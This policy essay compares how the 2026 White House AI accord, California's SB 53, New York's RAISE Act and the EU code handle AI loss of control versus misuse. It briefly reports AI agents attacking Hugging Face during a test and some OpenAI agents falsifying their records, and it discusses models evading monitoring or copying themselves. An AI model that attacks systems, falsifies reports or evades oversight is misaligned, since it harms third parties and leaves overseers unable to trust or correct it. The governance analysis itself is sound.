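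On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) calls it Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", and Trump described it as "morally binding".

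Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the accord should give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)), which is almost exactly the opposite of misalignment. So the federal measure most clearly connected to misaligned AI came from companies talking about their own products. Their motives were partly commercial, since Zuckerberg mentioned customers as well as the American people.

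The accord at first had no dates. On 3 December the White House published the ones that officials had agreed with the companies, as The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

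A company had four weeks from the announcement to hire an auditor, but the auditor had no deadline to finish. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler criticises the accord for letting companies define their own oversight. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules could approve a company with weak rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", and its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

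McKee (2026) offers a useful test of such promises in *Who Can Say No?*. He argues that control requires someone who can detect a serious fault, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and undo what was done, and who would face consequences for failing to act. The accord's monitoring teams and auditors could detect problems, and a board committee could challenge a decision, but the published deadlines do not give anyone outside the company the power to stop a model. McKee does not object to starting small, though. Almost all of the 50 older control mechanisms he examined began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for everyone else.

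Jay Clayton, who now holds Tulsi Gabbard's old post as Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. In March, the agencies' foreign remit seemed to explain well why their chiefs said so little about American models. Clayton's appointment shows that a president can still put an intelligence chief in charge of domestic AI policy. It also meant that a security official was supervising promises about how American models behave, which we would not expect if the claim about security agencies were right.

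The accord's name can mislead anyone searching the legislative record. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the accord uses the phrase for AI in general. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence, a possible future system, while the American government applies nearly the same word to chatbots that millions of people already use. A researcher who counted the word in both legislatures after September 2026 would be counting mentions of two different things.

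### How California, New York and the EU name loss of control

California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law exactly a year before the accord. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act covers three ways a model could do this: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

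The Act puts misuse and loss of control in one definition and gives both the same legal consequences. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and requires large developers to address the risk that such a model will get around oversight. The Commons business committee found no equivalent control in British law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties and a far smaller share of OpenAI's.

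Academics did more than security agencies to shape SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts to advise him. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. In a June 2025 report, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes much of what it recommended.

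New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature that same month. The version it passed counted a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested as a kind of safety incident, which describes misalignment more directly than anything in the American federal measures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after securing changes that took much of their language from California's law, so the final version refers to loss of control in much the same way. The changes also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the bill's best-known supporters.

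Of the three, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the fullest definition of loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. Developers of the most powerful models must always assess this risk, along with those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from cyber-attacks and from harmful manipulation. Independent experts led the drafting, with Bengio among the chairs, and about 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants commented.

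Companies can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This meets more of McKee's test than the accord does, because an outsider can stop the system. Meta signed the accord but refused to sign the European code.

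California, New York and the EU institutions have no intelligence chief who presents a yearly threat assessment on AI to their legislators, and their measures name loss of control. This fits the claim that security agencies draw attention away from it. But the measures may also name it because Democrats control both state governments and the EU regulates many products more tightly than the United States does. Britain also weakens the comparison, because MI5's chief did talk about loss of control and Parliament passed no law.

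### Measures that address both threats

Testing models, reporting incidents and protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) can all reduce both kinds of harm. How much these measures help with misalignment depends on details that summaries of a law often leave out.

Tests can measure whether a model deceives the people checking it, as well as how well it can hack. Such deception is mostly a misalignment problem. The June order allows early access, but its benchmarks, as Andy Ogles described them, measure cyber capabilities. Adding deception tests would probably require more staff and time but no new legal principle. Testing can also be dangerous, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

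What a company must report depends on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a company must report loss of control if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their records, so this clause arguably applied, though the falsifications may have been too small to count. A definition like New York's first one, based on what a model did without anyone asking, would have made the case much clearer.

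Strong protection of a model's weights makes it harder for a Chinese spy to steal the model and for the model to copy itself to another computer. The European code therefore treats theft and self-copying as the same type of serious security breach, which companies must report within five days. But protecting the weights would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents could attack without copying OpenAI's model elsewhere.

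Other measures mainly address one kind of threat. The chip rule, the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek and AISI's criminal misuse team target threats from people or states. The Alignment Project focuses on how models behave, although a model that reliably follows its developer's intentions might also be better at refusing to help a criminal. A government that wanted to protect against both threats cheaply could start with the measures that address both and add misalignment to their definitions.

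### Did the security frame decide the outcome?

This pattern has at least three explanations. The first is that talk of national security diverts effort from misalignment to hostile actors. Some evidence from Washington supports this. The administration set up classified tests for hacking, but not the loss-of-control tests that Beall had requested. Congress also focused the AI provisions in its defence acts mainly on China rather than on misaligned AI.

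That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a misalignment programme may have had no chance with or without China. Mythos had also given the government an urgent reason to start with hacking. The first explanation fits Britain less well. AISI lost its focus on bias when it took on the security label, but it kept its alignment team and soon had more money for alignment research.

The second explanation is that misalignment work can win approval when it is labelled "security". AISI is the best example, since Kyle mentioned risks from the models themselves in a statement that otherwise dealt largely with weapons and crime. An official nervous about funding research into runaway AI might well have found "serious AI risks with security implications" easier to defend. But grants are cheap, and when more than 70 parliamentarians used the same label to ask for a ban, the government refused. California,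 New York and the EU passed rules on loss of control without relying on that label.

The third explanation, commercial and economic interests, best explains how strict the measures are. Officials described a threat from adversaries, but companies had a large say in how long the government could examine a model for it. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed version allowed 30. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. PPC Land (2026) attributes the delay in signing to industry objections, including from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also points to industry influence in its headline.

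The same thing happened where security agencies had little part in the debate. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and many technology companies opposed the bill. SB 53 dropped that requirement. New York cut its fines. In Britain, Kyle's press release put economic growth in its title and announced an agreement with Anthropic alongside AISI's new security role. At the signing of the White House accord, the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

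Companies can have commercial reasons to support regulation. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state AI laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that operates across the country might prefer a single demanding law to a different one in every state. Around the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that refers to "catastrophic risks" (Rep. Obernolte's office, *The Great American AI Act*). The bill defines AI partly as a system that acts "without significant human oversight", but that phrase comes from a 2018 defence law and is not a warning about loss of control.

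Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, would have gone further by creating a compulsory federal programme to test for loss of control and for weaponisation by foreign adversaries. The bill shows that legislators can combine both frames in one measure, but it had not become law by September 2026, when Blumenthal was still arguing for compulsory audits.

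The chip rule is the hardest case for the commercial explanation. Licensing makes it harder to sell American chips in a large market, yet the government made it binding while leaving promises about the safety of American models voluntary. The government seems willing to impose costs on companies to counter a Chinese threat, but not to guard against a misaligned model. But the chip industry had prevailed earlier. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American customers first, and Congress left it out of the 2026 defence act.

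American AI developers also stand to gain from chip controls, because their Chinese competitors need the chips. Anthropic has long argued for tighter controls, and its reasons can be both commercial and sincere. So the November rule had the support of part of the AI industry as well as a security argument, whereas a binding limit on how American companies train their models would have had to overcome opposition from much of that industry. The security framing probably affected which companies bore a cost, but a measure still had a much better chance when some powerful companies also wanted it.
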